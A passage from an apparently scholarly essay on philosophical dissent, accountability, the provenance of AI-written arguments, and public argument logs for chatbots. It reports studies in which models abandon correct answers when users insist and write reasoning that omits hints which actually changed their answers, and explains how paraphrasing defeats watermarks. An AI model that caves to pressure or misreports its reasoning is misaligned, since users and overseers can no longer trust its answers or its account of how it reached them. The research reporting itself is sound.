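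By a rough calculation, a philosopher gains much less from a Lean check than a mathematician does. Suppose each step in an unchecked argument has a 99.9% chance of being correct. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps then has only a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and a Lean check raises this to nearly 100%. The argument about Plum has three steps, so the chance that they are all correct is already 99.7%. If a reader gives each of its four premises an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 66%. The check raises her confidence in the whole argument from 65.4% to 65.6%.

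Braham thinks more of philosophy is checkable than this example suggests, including whether Kant's different statements of the basic moral law are equivalent and whether a theory collapses into the one it was meant to avoid. Lin thinks people can debate most philosophical claims but can't check them. If a dissenter argues that the majority's premises contradict one another, a machine check could replace much of the trust that readers usually place in an author. It would do little for a dissenter who, like Pereboom, asks readers to accept a new premise.

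### Does having to answer make people think better?

Philosophers have to judge such premises for themselves, and psychologists have found that expecting to defend their views makes people judge more carefully only in some conditions. Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people respect the audience they will answer to, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

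Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 people for their thoughts and positions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. The researchers promised some participants complete confidentiality. They told the others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and either described that person as liberal or conservative or gave no description. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and half did so afterwards.

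Coders then rated how complex the thoughts were, from 1 to 7. Someone who mentioned only one side of the issue scored 1, someone who saw two sides but didn't connect them scored 3, and someone who explained how the two sides were related scored 5.

| Audience | Complexity when thoughts came first | Complexity when the position came first | Position when thoughts came first (higher is more liberal) |
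|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and didn't know what their audience believed. They seemed to be anticipating objections. When they knew what the audience believed, they shifted their own views toward those of the audience. When they had already committed to a position, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they put their effort into defending it.

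The gain from 1.56 to 2.05 is real but modest, and complex thinking isn't always correct. Still, the data offer some encouragement for dissenters. Among people who expected a liberal audience, those with more conservative opinions tended to think in more complex ways. The correlation was weak, at 0.24, and the researchers found nothing similar among people who expected a conservative audience.

Later work is just as mixed. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature to find out when accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or has no effect. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list studies with each kind of result. In some, accountable people judged probabilities better and paid more attention to evidence against their views. In others, they kept putting money into failing investments,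 or were more easily persuaded by reasoning that only sounded plausible.

### Referees, tenure and missing feedback

Anonymous refereeing is close to the condition that helped in the experiment, since an author doesn't know who will read her paper, but she can guess what her referees think. If a journal drew two referees at random from the philosophers who answered the 2020 survey, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one accepted or leaned toward compatibilism. A young philosopher can guess the views of her supervisor and future employers even more easily.

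Tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for serious cause, should free philosophers from this pressure. But they usually get it after years of trying to satisfy senior colleagues, and by then they have published positions to defend. If the experiment's results carry over to philosophers, accountability would encourage conformity before tenure and self-justification afterwards. That is a lot to infer from one session about politics. Pereboom also rewrote his first case, which shows that philosophers can respond to criticism of views they have held for years.

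Philosophers also rarely find out whether they were right. In advising intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers compared holding analysts accountable for how they reason with holding them accountable for whether their forecasts come true. They think accountability for results can protect dissenters. An analyst with an unpopular forecast may suffer for a while, but her employer can make it up to her if events prove her right. A philosopher who rejects compatibilism can't expect this, because no event will prove her right.

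Colleagues can judge a philosopher only by how she reasons. Tetlock and Mellers warn that this sort of accountability can turn into a ritual, in which reviewers who share an outlook miss the same errors. She is also unlikely to lose standing for a mistake that most of the profession shares. Fund managers sometimes act on a similar assumption, that they can't all be fired, and keep their forecasts close to one another's.

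### The dispute over Tuvel's article

In 2017, the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* published "In Defense of Transracialism" by Rebecca Tuvel, an assistant professor at Rhodes College. Tuvel, who supports accepting transgender people's decisions to change sex, argued that the same considerations support accepting decisions to change race. Daily Nous' *Philosopher's Article On Transracialism Sparks Controversy* describes an open letter that asked the journal to retract the article. The signatories complained, among other things, that Tuvel used terms that specialists reject, gave a transgender woman's former name, misrepresented the philosopher Charles Mills on race, and engaged too little with the work of women of colour. The letter had 830 signatures when it reached the journal, according to Anderson, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *Board of Directors' Statement (May 18, 2017)*.

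Some of what followed was ordinary accountability. Tuvel apologised for using the former name, said the journal would remove it, and accepted that she had cited too few first-person accounts by the people she discussed. Daily Nous compared the letter with the article and found that the complaint about Mills was false, the kind of error a published exchange can correct.

But Tuvel also received hate mail, and many people urged her to retract, warning that refusing would be devastating for her personally and professionally. The philosopher Kelly Oliver reported that some academics threatened that Tuvel would lose her chance of tenure, while others supported her in private and attacked her in public. When people called for discussion of the article, others replied that discussing it would dignify it. Kun's test requires discussion before any sanction, but Tuvel faced the sanction when the discussion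 had hardly begun.

The journal's associate editors apologised too, writing that the article should clearly not have been published. Eva and colleagues cite this as an example of an editorial team answering for what it publishes, but the associate editors advised on policy and had not accepted the article. Sally Scholz, the editor who had accepted it, refused to disown it. Scholz (2017) argued in *Editor’s Statement (May 6, 2017)* that editors must stand behind authors whose work they accept unless there is plagiarism or falsified data. The board of directors agreed, and the article stayed published. A committee on publishing ethics later found the associate editors' apology inappropriate, according to a *Chronicle of Higher Education* story quoted on the blog Butterflies and Wheels.

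Scholz and her co-editor, Shelley Wilcox, resigned in July, although they had followed the rules. Hypatia's *Board of Directors’ Statement (July 20, 2017)* (2017) blamed the apology for making their position impossible, and suspended the associate editors' authority.

On the critics' side, Anderson and colleagues wrote that outsiders who dismissed the anger were ignorant of how academic philosophy had treated marginalised groups. The sources describe protests, not a survey of specialists, so it is unclear how large a majority Tuvel was dissenting from. One dispute also can't show how often philosophers punish dissent. But other junior philosophers could see what had happened to her, and some may have decided to write about something else.

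### Nothing to lose

A chatbot that had written the same article would have had no tenure to lose, and hate mail could not have hurt it. This suggests that an AI could dissent more freely, publishing what people are afraid to. The earlier model of reputation gives a rough idea of the benefit. With the larger loss that dissenters may face, and its two-thirds threshold, philosophers publish 100 of their 300 theses and withhold 200, about 67 of which would have survived. An AI with nothing to lose could publish those 67, but critics would have to sort them from the other 133.

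Chatbots have no careers to protect, but they can still lack independence. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, which is rather like making someone answer to an audience whose preferences are known. In tests by Alnasser and colleagues, models gave up about one answer in six when a user merely insisted that it was wrong.

A developer whose chatbot defended Tuvel's thesis without being asked might face the same anger that *Hypatia* did, and it could train the next version to avoid the subject. That would change the answers in millions of conversations at once. Tuvel's critics could frighten individual philosophers, but they could not change what all of them wrote.

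An AI also misses the useful effect of accountability. Tetlock's participants thought hardest when they expected questions from someone whose views they didn't know. Asking a chatbot to list the best objections before it reaches a conclusion may well improve the answer, but the user has to think to ask.

People can sometimes dissent without risking punishment and still answer for their arguments. A junior philosopher with a thesis like Tuvel's could submit it under a pseudonym to the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*. A tenure committee couldn't punish her for it because it wouldn't know she was the author, and she could still reply to her critics.

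## What would knowing the source of an argument supply?

Readers of a pseudonymous paper usually assume that a person wrote it, but someone who finds a case against compatibilism on an unsigned blog can no longer assume that. Provenance is information about which person or AI model produced a text, and how. The author can disclose it, the AI's developer can hide a watermark in the wording or attach a signed record to the file, or a reader can try to work it out from the text.

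### How often authors disclose

Most journals rely on disclosure. He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026) examined 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those policies allowed it if declared.

To see whether authors complied, He and Bu collected the full text of 164,579 papers, of which 75,172 appeared between the start of 2023 and early 2025. They searched for the names of AI tools and for words such as "assist", then used a language model to classify whether each passage disclosed help with writing or only described AI used in the research. Of the 75,172 papers, 76, or 0.1%, disclosed such help. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that declared it.

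That ratio is rough. He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in large groups of abstracts, which can't distinguish papers a model polished from papers it wrote. They also counted only disclosures in the methods or acknowledgements, but a few journals ask for them in a cover letter or submission form. These problems would have to be very large to account for a gap of 40 to one.

Journal policies made little visible difference. AI use grew about as fast in journals without a policy as in journals with one. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and they published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, so authors may have been no more likely to disclose it where the rules required them to.

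### Why authors keep quiet

Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that authors stay quiet because disclosure would hurt their standing. Colleagues may think less of a paper as soon as they see the declaration, which stays with the paper permanently. This matters far more for a paper that could make a career than for a minor one, so Loi expects readers to learn least about the papers that turn out to be most important. Loi gives no data to test this reasoning.

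Authors can understate their use of AI without lying. Suppose a philosopher finds an objection to Pereboom during long conversations with a chatbot and then writes the paper herself. She may decide that the help was not "substantial", since nobody has defined the word. She may remember the months of writing better than the conversations. She may compare herself with people who submit whole chatbot essays and conclude that she barely used AI. Or she may write that she consulted AI tools during drafting, which is true but tells readers very little.

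An author gains by disclosing AI use only if she is likely enough to be caught hiding it. Suppose disclosing lowers her standing by 2 points, while getting caught lowers it by 10. If the chance of getting caught is q, hiding lowers her standing by 10q points on average, so disclosing is better for her only if q is above 1/5. At journals that never check, q is close to zero. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026) says that some authors know publishers don't check carefully. Its writer, who owns a company that edits papers for academics, also reports a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from texts.

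Loi's title names an imaginary journal for AI-assisted moral philosophy. In a journal where everyone used AI openly, declaring AI use would no longer single anyone out. Loi proposes that each paper come with a public record in five parts: a short declaration, an index, the author's case that the record is adequate, documents from the writing process, and records of how the work developed. Readers should be able to tell from it where the author used her own judgement and whether she understands and endorses the result. AI models drafted Loi's paper under Loi's direction, and Loi published such a record with it, but concedes that a model could fabricate one.

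The *Journal of Medical Ethics* asks for much less. According to Loi, it requires authors to declare whether they used no AI, used it in a limited way that they specify, or used it substantially. Because everyone must make this declaration, making it doesn't single anyone out, though what an author declares still might.

### Watermarks and signed records

Developers can show where a text came from without the author's help. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each step, based on the previous token, and the model chooses tokens from one half more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured halves.

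In an unmarked text of n tokens, about n/2 will come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If g tokens do, the strength of the evidence is

z = (g − n/2)/(√n/2).

Suppose the watermark raises the favoured share to 65%. A text of 400 tokens then has 260 favoured tokens where chance predicts 200, so z is 6, which about one unmarked text in a billion would reach. If the user then has another model paraphrase the text, and only a quarter of the original pairs of neighbouring tokens survive, the favoured share falls to about 54% and z to 1.5, which about one unmarked text in 15 would reach.

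A watermark also requires a developer willing to install it. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave it out.

Signed metadata is a record that accompanies a text and can show which model version produced it and when. The developer signs the record and a fingerprint of the text with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither has changed. The signature is extremely hard to forge but easy to remove, since a user who copies the words into an email leaves the record behind. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about who wrote a text from a missing signature.

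*EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the European Commission has not identified any single marking technique that meets the standards of the EU's AI Act, so developers have to combine several. Using both metadata and a watermark helps when someone copies text, because copying removes only the metadata, though a paraphrase can defeat both.

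### Detecting AI from the text

Detectors work without anyone's cooperation. They were very unreliable three years ago, as Noichl notes, but the best are now accurate on English texts of reasonable length. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared general AI models with specialised detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

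Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 120 of them entirely AI-written. At Carbon's error rates, the journal would catch about 116 of these and wrongly flag only one human paper in every 11 such batches. The chance of getting caught would be far above 1/5, the point at which authors do better by disclosing. Noichl puts the price of a Pangram check at around five dollars a paper, so journals could afford the checks that would give these authors a reason to disclose.

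But many papers are partly the work of humans. Desai and colleagues therefore asked models to judge separately who wrote a text and who came up with its ideas. The table gives the percentage of judgements that Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model overall, got right on a sample of 860 documents.

| Ideas from | Prose from | Fable on prose | Fable on ideas | Carbon on prose | Carbon on ideas |
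|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| AI | Human | 100 | 98 | 100 | 62 |
| AI | AI | 96.5 | 89.2 | 96.5 | 93.7 |
| Human | AI | 81.2 | 99.3 | 78.6 | 98 |

The scores for prose in the last row are lower partly because the test counted even a light AI edit as AI prose. The second row matters more for philosophy because it covers people who put a chatbot's ideas into their own words. Fable detected nearly all of these cases, but they were stories, where an openly stated moral is one clue that AI supplied the ideas. A philosophy paper states its conclusion openly whoever thought of it, so detectors may do worse there.

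### Which AI was it?

A critic who learns that AI wrote an argument still doesn't know where to send an objection. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the laboratory behind AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The best three models were right at least about 98% of the time when the text came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. On texts from eight other laboratories, even Fable was right only 35% of the time. All three attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, possibly because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. Critics who relied on style could therefore blame Anthropic for another company's argument.

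Style is even less useful for identifying a version. Fable named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Since a version is the best candidate for having a track record, critics would need developers to attach an identifier. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, calls for technical provenance systems to support trust in AI that shapes what people know. For philosophical arguments, a useful identifier would have at least four parts.

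| Part | What it names | What a critic could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Report a fault in the model |
| Version | One set of weights | Compare the argument with others from the same weights |
| Operator | The company that runs the chatbot | Ask what standing instructions it gave the model |
| Conversation | One exchange with a user | Find out, with permission, whether the user asked for that side |

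The conversation number would make it possible to check whether the dissent was unprompted or requested, but it could also expose the user. It might work like a car's number plate, which anybody can write down but only an authority can match to a person. The number would have to be stored in a watermark or signed metadata, so a user could remove it by removing the watermark or metadata.

### What it costs people who write anonymously

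The models that detect AI text can also name human authors. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, and Fable had no web access or list of candidates. It named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It did the same for 56% of another 398 private reviews, but only six people wrote those. Fable also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

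Given these results, a philosopher who publishes under a pseudonym to protect her chance of tenure risks being identified, since a colleague could paste her paper into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Being little known gives her some protection, but she loses it as she publishes more under her own name. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote fewer than 2% of the texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, but 92% of the stories by authors it rated as very familiar.

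She could ask an AI to disguise her style so that a model is less likely to trace the paper to her. When Desai and colleagues tried this on the private reviews, two models' success rates fell from about 41% to about 15%. But a detector may then flag her paper as AI-written, and an editor might believe a chatbot wrote it.

Referees face the same exposure. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, notes that reviewers who now sign their reports tend to be senior and secure, and doubts that academics would trust curious authors not to look up who reviewed them. A commenter replies that philosophers can often guess who wrote a paper already, and that blind review has long depended partly on their choosing not to find out. But if junior referees become afraid of exposure, they may soften their criticism.

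A match in style doesn't prove authorship either. Desai and colleagues gave Opus only a username and a forum and had it imitate the Reddit user. For 45% of the 166 users who were familiar to Opus and whom it could recognise from real comments, it mistook at least one of two imitations for the user's own writing. People could therefore blame a philosopher for an argument that a chatbot wrote in her style.

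### Does a label change what readers believe?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers give an argument less weight when they are told that AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

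The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label. Chance could easily explain both differences. The experiment can't rule out a small effect, but its margin of error suggests that an AI label reduces this gain by at most 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the message's effect. Older participants, however, responded less favorably to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

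Other experiments have found a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured changes in opinion, which may not match what people say about an argument's quality.

If the students in our example judge Pereboom's argument by its premises, a label shouldn't affect them much, but it should make them more careful about details they can't check, such as what McKenna conceded. In the experiment, labels made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the messages were. Trusting the labeled messages did no harm there because the researchers had already corrected the factual errors, but nobody does this for a chatbot's user. The experiment also gave everyone a message to read, so it couldn't test whether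 labels help people decide what to read, which was Schwitzgebel's main reason for wanting to know the author.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires developers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. It also requires organisations and professionals to disclose the use of AI when they publish text that it generated or altered to inform the public on matters of public interest.

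The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain an exception to the disclosure rule. Publishers need no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

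Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, introduced that extension. The extension has now expired, so both rules apply in full. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

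The disclosure rule would apply to only some philosophical dissent. It doesn't cover a hobbyist who posts an AI-written essay on a personal blog, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A think tank that publishes an AI-written article on assisted dying probably has to label it, but a technical paper on possible worlds may not count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. A journal could publish either without a label if its editors reviewed the text and took responsibility for it. Readers might then never learn that AI wrote the text, but they would know which editors to complain to.

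### What critics could do with the information

Suppose marking worked perfectly and the chatbot's answer to the student carried a full identifier. If she found that the answer misreported McKenna, she could add the error to a public list for that version. If others then checked 500 of the version's claims about philosophers and found 20 false, the next reader could expect about 4% of such claims to be wrong, give or take two percentage points. A reader who found five essays against compatibilism could also see that they all came from one version and avoid counting them as independent opinions.

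Knowing an argument's source would therefore give critics much of the information that Kun's test requires, a party to question, and a record that can grow. However, no one would have to reply, and a bad record would still not harm the version.

A company can owe a fine under Article 50 for failing to label an argument, even a sound one. These fines don't supply the missing sanction for bad reasoning, because a company owes nothing for a terrible argument with the right label.

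## What would a public record of the argument supply?

A critic can use a label to identify which version of a chatbot produced an argument, but not to find out whether the argument's premises have since been withdrawn. McKenna could look up Pereboom's premises in print, and readers could later see that Pereboom had rewritten the first case. An argument log, a lasting public record of premises, inferences, objections, replies and withdrawals, would let people check a chatbot's premises and see later changes in the same way.

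### Hamblin's commitment store

The idea comes from the Australian logician Charles Hamblin, who argued in *Fallacies* (1970) that formal logic can't explain some familiar mistakes in reasoning. According to notes on the book from McMaster University, one of these is begging the question, or assuming what you set out to prove. "It is raining, so it is raining" is valid. To see what is wrong with it, we need to know what the other person has already accepted.

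Hamblin gave each speaker in a dialogue a "commitment store", a running list of what that speaker has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Each new statement the speaker makes must be consistent with the list.

The list need not match what the speaker believes. *A dialogue model of belief* gives the example of a suspect who confesses to murder on videotape and is then committed to the confession, whatever he thinks. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, recalls Hamblin's seminars and explains that beliefs and other inner states played no part in Hamblin's theory of dialogue. Commitment stores therefore suit chatbots well, because we can list what a chatbot has asserted without deciding whether it believes anything.

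In 1984 the philosopher Douglas Walton published a small system of this kind, called CB. Four of its rules matter most here:

- Stating a claim adds it to the speaker's store.
- Saying "no commitment" to a claim removes it.
- A speaker asked "Why?" about a claim must withdraw it or give a statement from which it follows.
- A speaker can't withdraw a claim that someone has shown to follow immediately from other claims in the speaker's store.

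Because of the last rule, someone who accepts that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human can't refuse to accept that Socrates is mortal. But as Mackenzie notes, a speaker can always avoid this by withdrawing one of the premises.

Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, points out that Hamblin's own game let a player answer "no commitment" to every question. Walton's later games give players hidden commitments as well as open ones. If a player denies a hidden commitment, it moves to her open list, where her opponent can use it to defeat her. That deters a player who wants to win, but not a chatbot that answers every question about free will with "I take no position", because the chatbot isn't playing a game it could lose.

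### Binding later instances

A new instance starts without a record of what earlier ones asserted, but the software that runs a chatbot could supply one without changing the model's weights. When a user raised free will, the software would look up the version's current store and add it to the instance's input.

The instance might still ignore the list. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested six models as narrators of interactive stories that had to respect established facts and commitments. GPT-5.2 did best, with a survival rate of 42% after 20 turns, which implies a failure risk of about 4% per turn if the risk was constant. GPT-5.2 had almost never given in to insistence in the tests by Alnasser and colleagues, so a model can be firm under pressure and still lose track of what it has said. Newer models may do better.

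Models also make mistakes about who can cancel a commitment. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), models made promises in group chats. When the person they had promised cancelled the promise, smaller models acknowledged the cancellation but later lost track of it. Larger models kept track but let the wrong people release them, because they did what the latest speaker asked. Telling them the rule for who can cancel a promise, or giving them a record of whom each promise was owed to, removed most of these errors. The paper recommends also recording each promise's status and who changed it.

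For philosophical arguments, a binding log would need at least these rules:

1. Each entry has a date, the version's identifier and a status: standing, revised or withdrawn.
2. An instance that argues about a logged topic starts from the current store and can depart from it only by entering a change.
3. Each change cites an objection in the log, so a user can't force a withdrawal just by insisting.
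4. Withdrawn claims stay visible. CB deletes them, but a track record needs them.
5. A new version must adopt or withdraw each inherited claim before it relies on the old record.

The first entry needs particular care. If a version gives different answers in different conversations, the log could commit it to whichever answer came first. The developer could ask the question 100 times before making an entry and publish how often the version gave each answer.

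The rules should also make it fairly easy to withdraw a claim. Walton distinguishes an inquiry, which builds on established premises so that nobody should need to retract much, from a critical discussion, in which people test each other's views. Philosophy is mostly critical discussion. Walton and Erik Krabbe's book *Commitment in Dialogue* is about when arguers may drop their commitments. If readers treated every withdrawal as a failure, developers would have a reason to train models never to withdraw anything.

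### An argument as a log

Suppose a chatbot argues against compatibilism, the majority view in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. It uses a version of the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen made famous. The log divides the argument into five entries.

| Entry | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Premise | If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything anyone does. |
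| P2 | Premise | Nobody has a choice about the distant past. |
| P3 | Premise | Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature. |
| S | Support claim | If nobody has a choice about two facts, nobody has a choice about any fact that the two together entail. |
| C | Conclusion | If determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything they do. |

A critic then records an objection to S. Suppose you had a coin in your pocket yesterday and never tossed it. You had no choice about its not landing heads, because you couldn't have made sure of heads. The same goes for tails. Together these two facts entail that the coin landed neither way. But you did have a choice about that, since you could have tossed it.

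| Outcome | What the chatbot enters | What happens to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | If determinism is true, a toss would have had a fixed result. You could therefore have made the coin land heads, or else made it land tails, even if you couldn't have known which. | All five entries stand, and the chatbot is now committed to the reply too. |
| Revision | S2: If two facts would have held whatever anyone had been able to do, so would any fact that the two together entail. | S2 replaces S, and new versions of P2, P3 and C match its wording. |
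| Withdrawal | No commitment to S. | P1 to P3 stand, but they no longer support C. |

The reply gives critics something new to attack. They could point out that S covers every case, including coins that fall at random, and the chatbot would then have to restrict S or give it up.

The revision handles the coin case, because "it didn't land heads" might have been false if you had tossed the coin. Van Inwagen made a similar change to the argument after accepting an objection of this kind that Thomas McKay and David Johnson published in 1996. But the new P3 is easier to deny, since it implies that the laws would have been the same whichever of their available actions people had taken. David Lewis held that people in a deterministic world can act differently, and that if they did, some actual law would not have held. A reader of the log could see that the dispute had moved from S to P3.

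Withdrawing S doesn't show that C is false or that compatibilism is true. But if a critic now asks "Why C?", CB's rules require the chatbot to find another argument for C or withdraw C too.

With a public record of the argument and the objections to it, the next student to ask a chatbot about free will would get the version of the argument that had survived those objections, or learn that the chatbot had withdrawn it. Critics could then answer an argument once and have their answer affect later conversations, which they can't do now.

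A person or program has to keep the entries accurate. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), each debater has a store of statements that changes when they make, concede or retract a claim. Separate calls to a language model check whether a statement is already in the store and whether the speaker has just retracted something. Alnasser and colleagues found that such judgments can be hard even for people, so it would be safer to require the chatbot to mark each reply, revision or withdrawal.

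### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, who moved from philosophy into the AI and software industry, are building Pensatura, a system with much of this structure (Clay 2026, *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*). It divides a philosophical question into tasks for AI models, which look into sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an answer. It keeps the results so that they can be used or challenged in later inquiries.

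Each stored argument has premises and an explicit claim about how they together support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections, as S did with the coin. When Pensatura interprets an author, it keeps the source and any rival readings, and separates what the author argued from later improvements. A reader who doubted a report of McKenna's view could check the passage it was based on.

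The prototype uses Lean to check arguments it has formalized, though Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof may not match the prose argument it came from. The prototype can also assess probabilities, which matters because most philosophical premises are neither certain nor refuted. For example, if a reader judged each part of the consequence argument independently, an objection that cut her confidence in S from 90% to 45% would also halve her confidence that the whole argument was sound.

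For now, Pensatura covers philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give a system that helped design its own tests. Clay is impressed by the prototype and wants to extend it to other subjects. But Clay asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success, so there is no agreed standard yet for judging whether Pensatura's philosophy is good.

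Justin Weinberg, the editor of Daily Nous, wrote in his introduction to Clay's post that he doubts philosophy is mainly about producing answers, dislikes the drive toward "philosophical efficiency", and worries about what such technology might replace. His doubt about answers also applies to logs in general, since some arguments don't divide neatly into premises. Lewis's case for modal realism could be logged as two premises, "a theory is worth believing if its benefits outweigh its costs" and "this theory's benefits outweigh its costs", but the second would contain nearly everything in dispute.

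Pensatura also raises objections to its own arguments. These are useful, but they count for less than objections from outsiders, because the same gap in a model's training could both produce a bad argument and keep the model from detecting the flaw.

### The argument and the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer could log that as well. Loi's proposed journal would similarly ask authors for documents from the writing process. But such records are about how an argument was produced, and a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to that.

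Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates.

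A model's explanation can be a good justification for its answer even when it is a false account of how the model got there. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. That method proves that the answer is 95, even though the model didn't use it.

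The same applies to the consequence argument. If a chatbot produced it only because the user seemed to dislike compatibilism, the coin example would be just as good an objection to S, and S2 just as good a repair. Critics can therefore judge the public argument without knowing what produced it. The model's reasoning matters more to someone who can't assess the argument and wants to know whether the chatbot was just agreeing with her. If developers publish that reasoning, they should keep it separate from the commitments, because it may include premises the model considered but rejected.

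### Who would read it?

Mathematicians have already had to deal with a very large public record. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result, and every paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. At 20 hours per paper, a specialist would need more than seven years of full-time work to check them all.

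About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that readers should test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for these papers. Three of the papers without Lean code were retracted within weeks because of a sign error.

A philosophical log could grow even faster. Pensatura uses about 2 billion tokens a day, or roughly 1.5 billion words. If 1% of that daily output became log entries, about 125 people would have to read for eight hours a day, at 250 words a minute, to keep up. Clay expects Pensatura to use hundreds of billions of tokens a day by the end of March 2027.

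AI could do some of the checking. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to formalize published theories, search for counterexamples and explore thousands of positions, more than people could manage. But Strohmaier says there are always more counterexamples to consider, so machine checking would also lengthen the log.

Readers could check a random sample of entries instead of the whole log. If a reader draws 60 entries at random and finds no clear fault in any of them, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the entries have one. At an hour per entry, this takes 60 hours however long the log is. Sampling works for plain faults, such as an invalid step or a misreported author, but not for disputed premises.

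A limit on replies would also help, because a chatbot can answer every objection within seconds, and a critic who gives up from exhaustion has not been refuted. Players of CB agree in advance on how many moves the game will last. A log could allow, say, three replies to each objection, after which the chatbot would have to revise the claim, withdraw it or leave it marked as disputed.

### Private conversations

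Most AI dissent happens in private, and a student who asks whether anyone deserves blame may be thinking about something she did. A public log would only have to include the chatbot's premises and any objection she agrees to publish. Removing her name might not protect her, since Claude Fable 5.2 has used style to identify who wrote many anonymous texts. To hide her style, the chatbot could restate her objection in standard wording, but she would have to check that this hadn't weakened it.

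Leaving conversations out of the record can make a poor source look reliable, because a user might log only the arguments that survived objections, perhaps by luck. To prevent this, the developer could publish a count of the arguments that a model version produced on a topic, including those whose content stayed private.

With a public log of a chatbot's arguments, critics could see what a version of it stands by, require later instances of that version to answer an objection, and count how many of its arguments had failed. The log would supply much of the answerability that chatbots lack and a basis for a track record, but it would not give them a stake in the argument. Van Inwagen had defended his argument for about 20 years before he conceded that it needed repair, while a chatbot could enter the same concession in seconds without losing anything.

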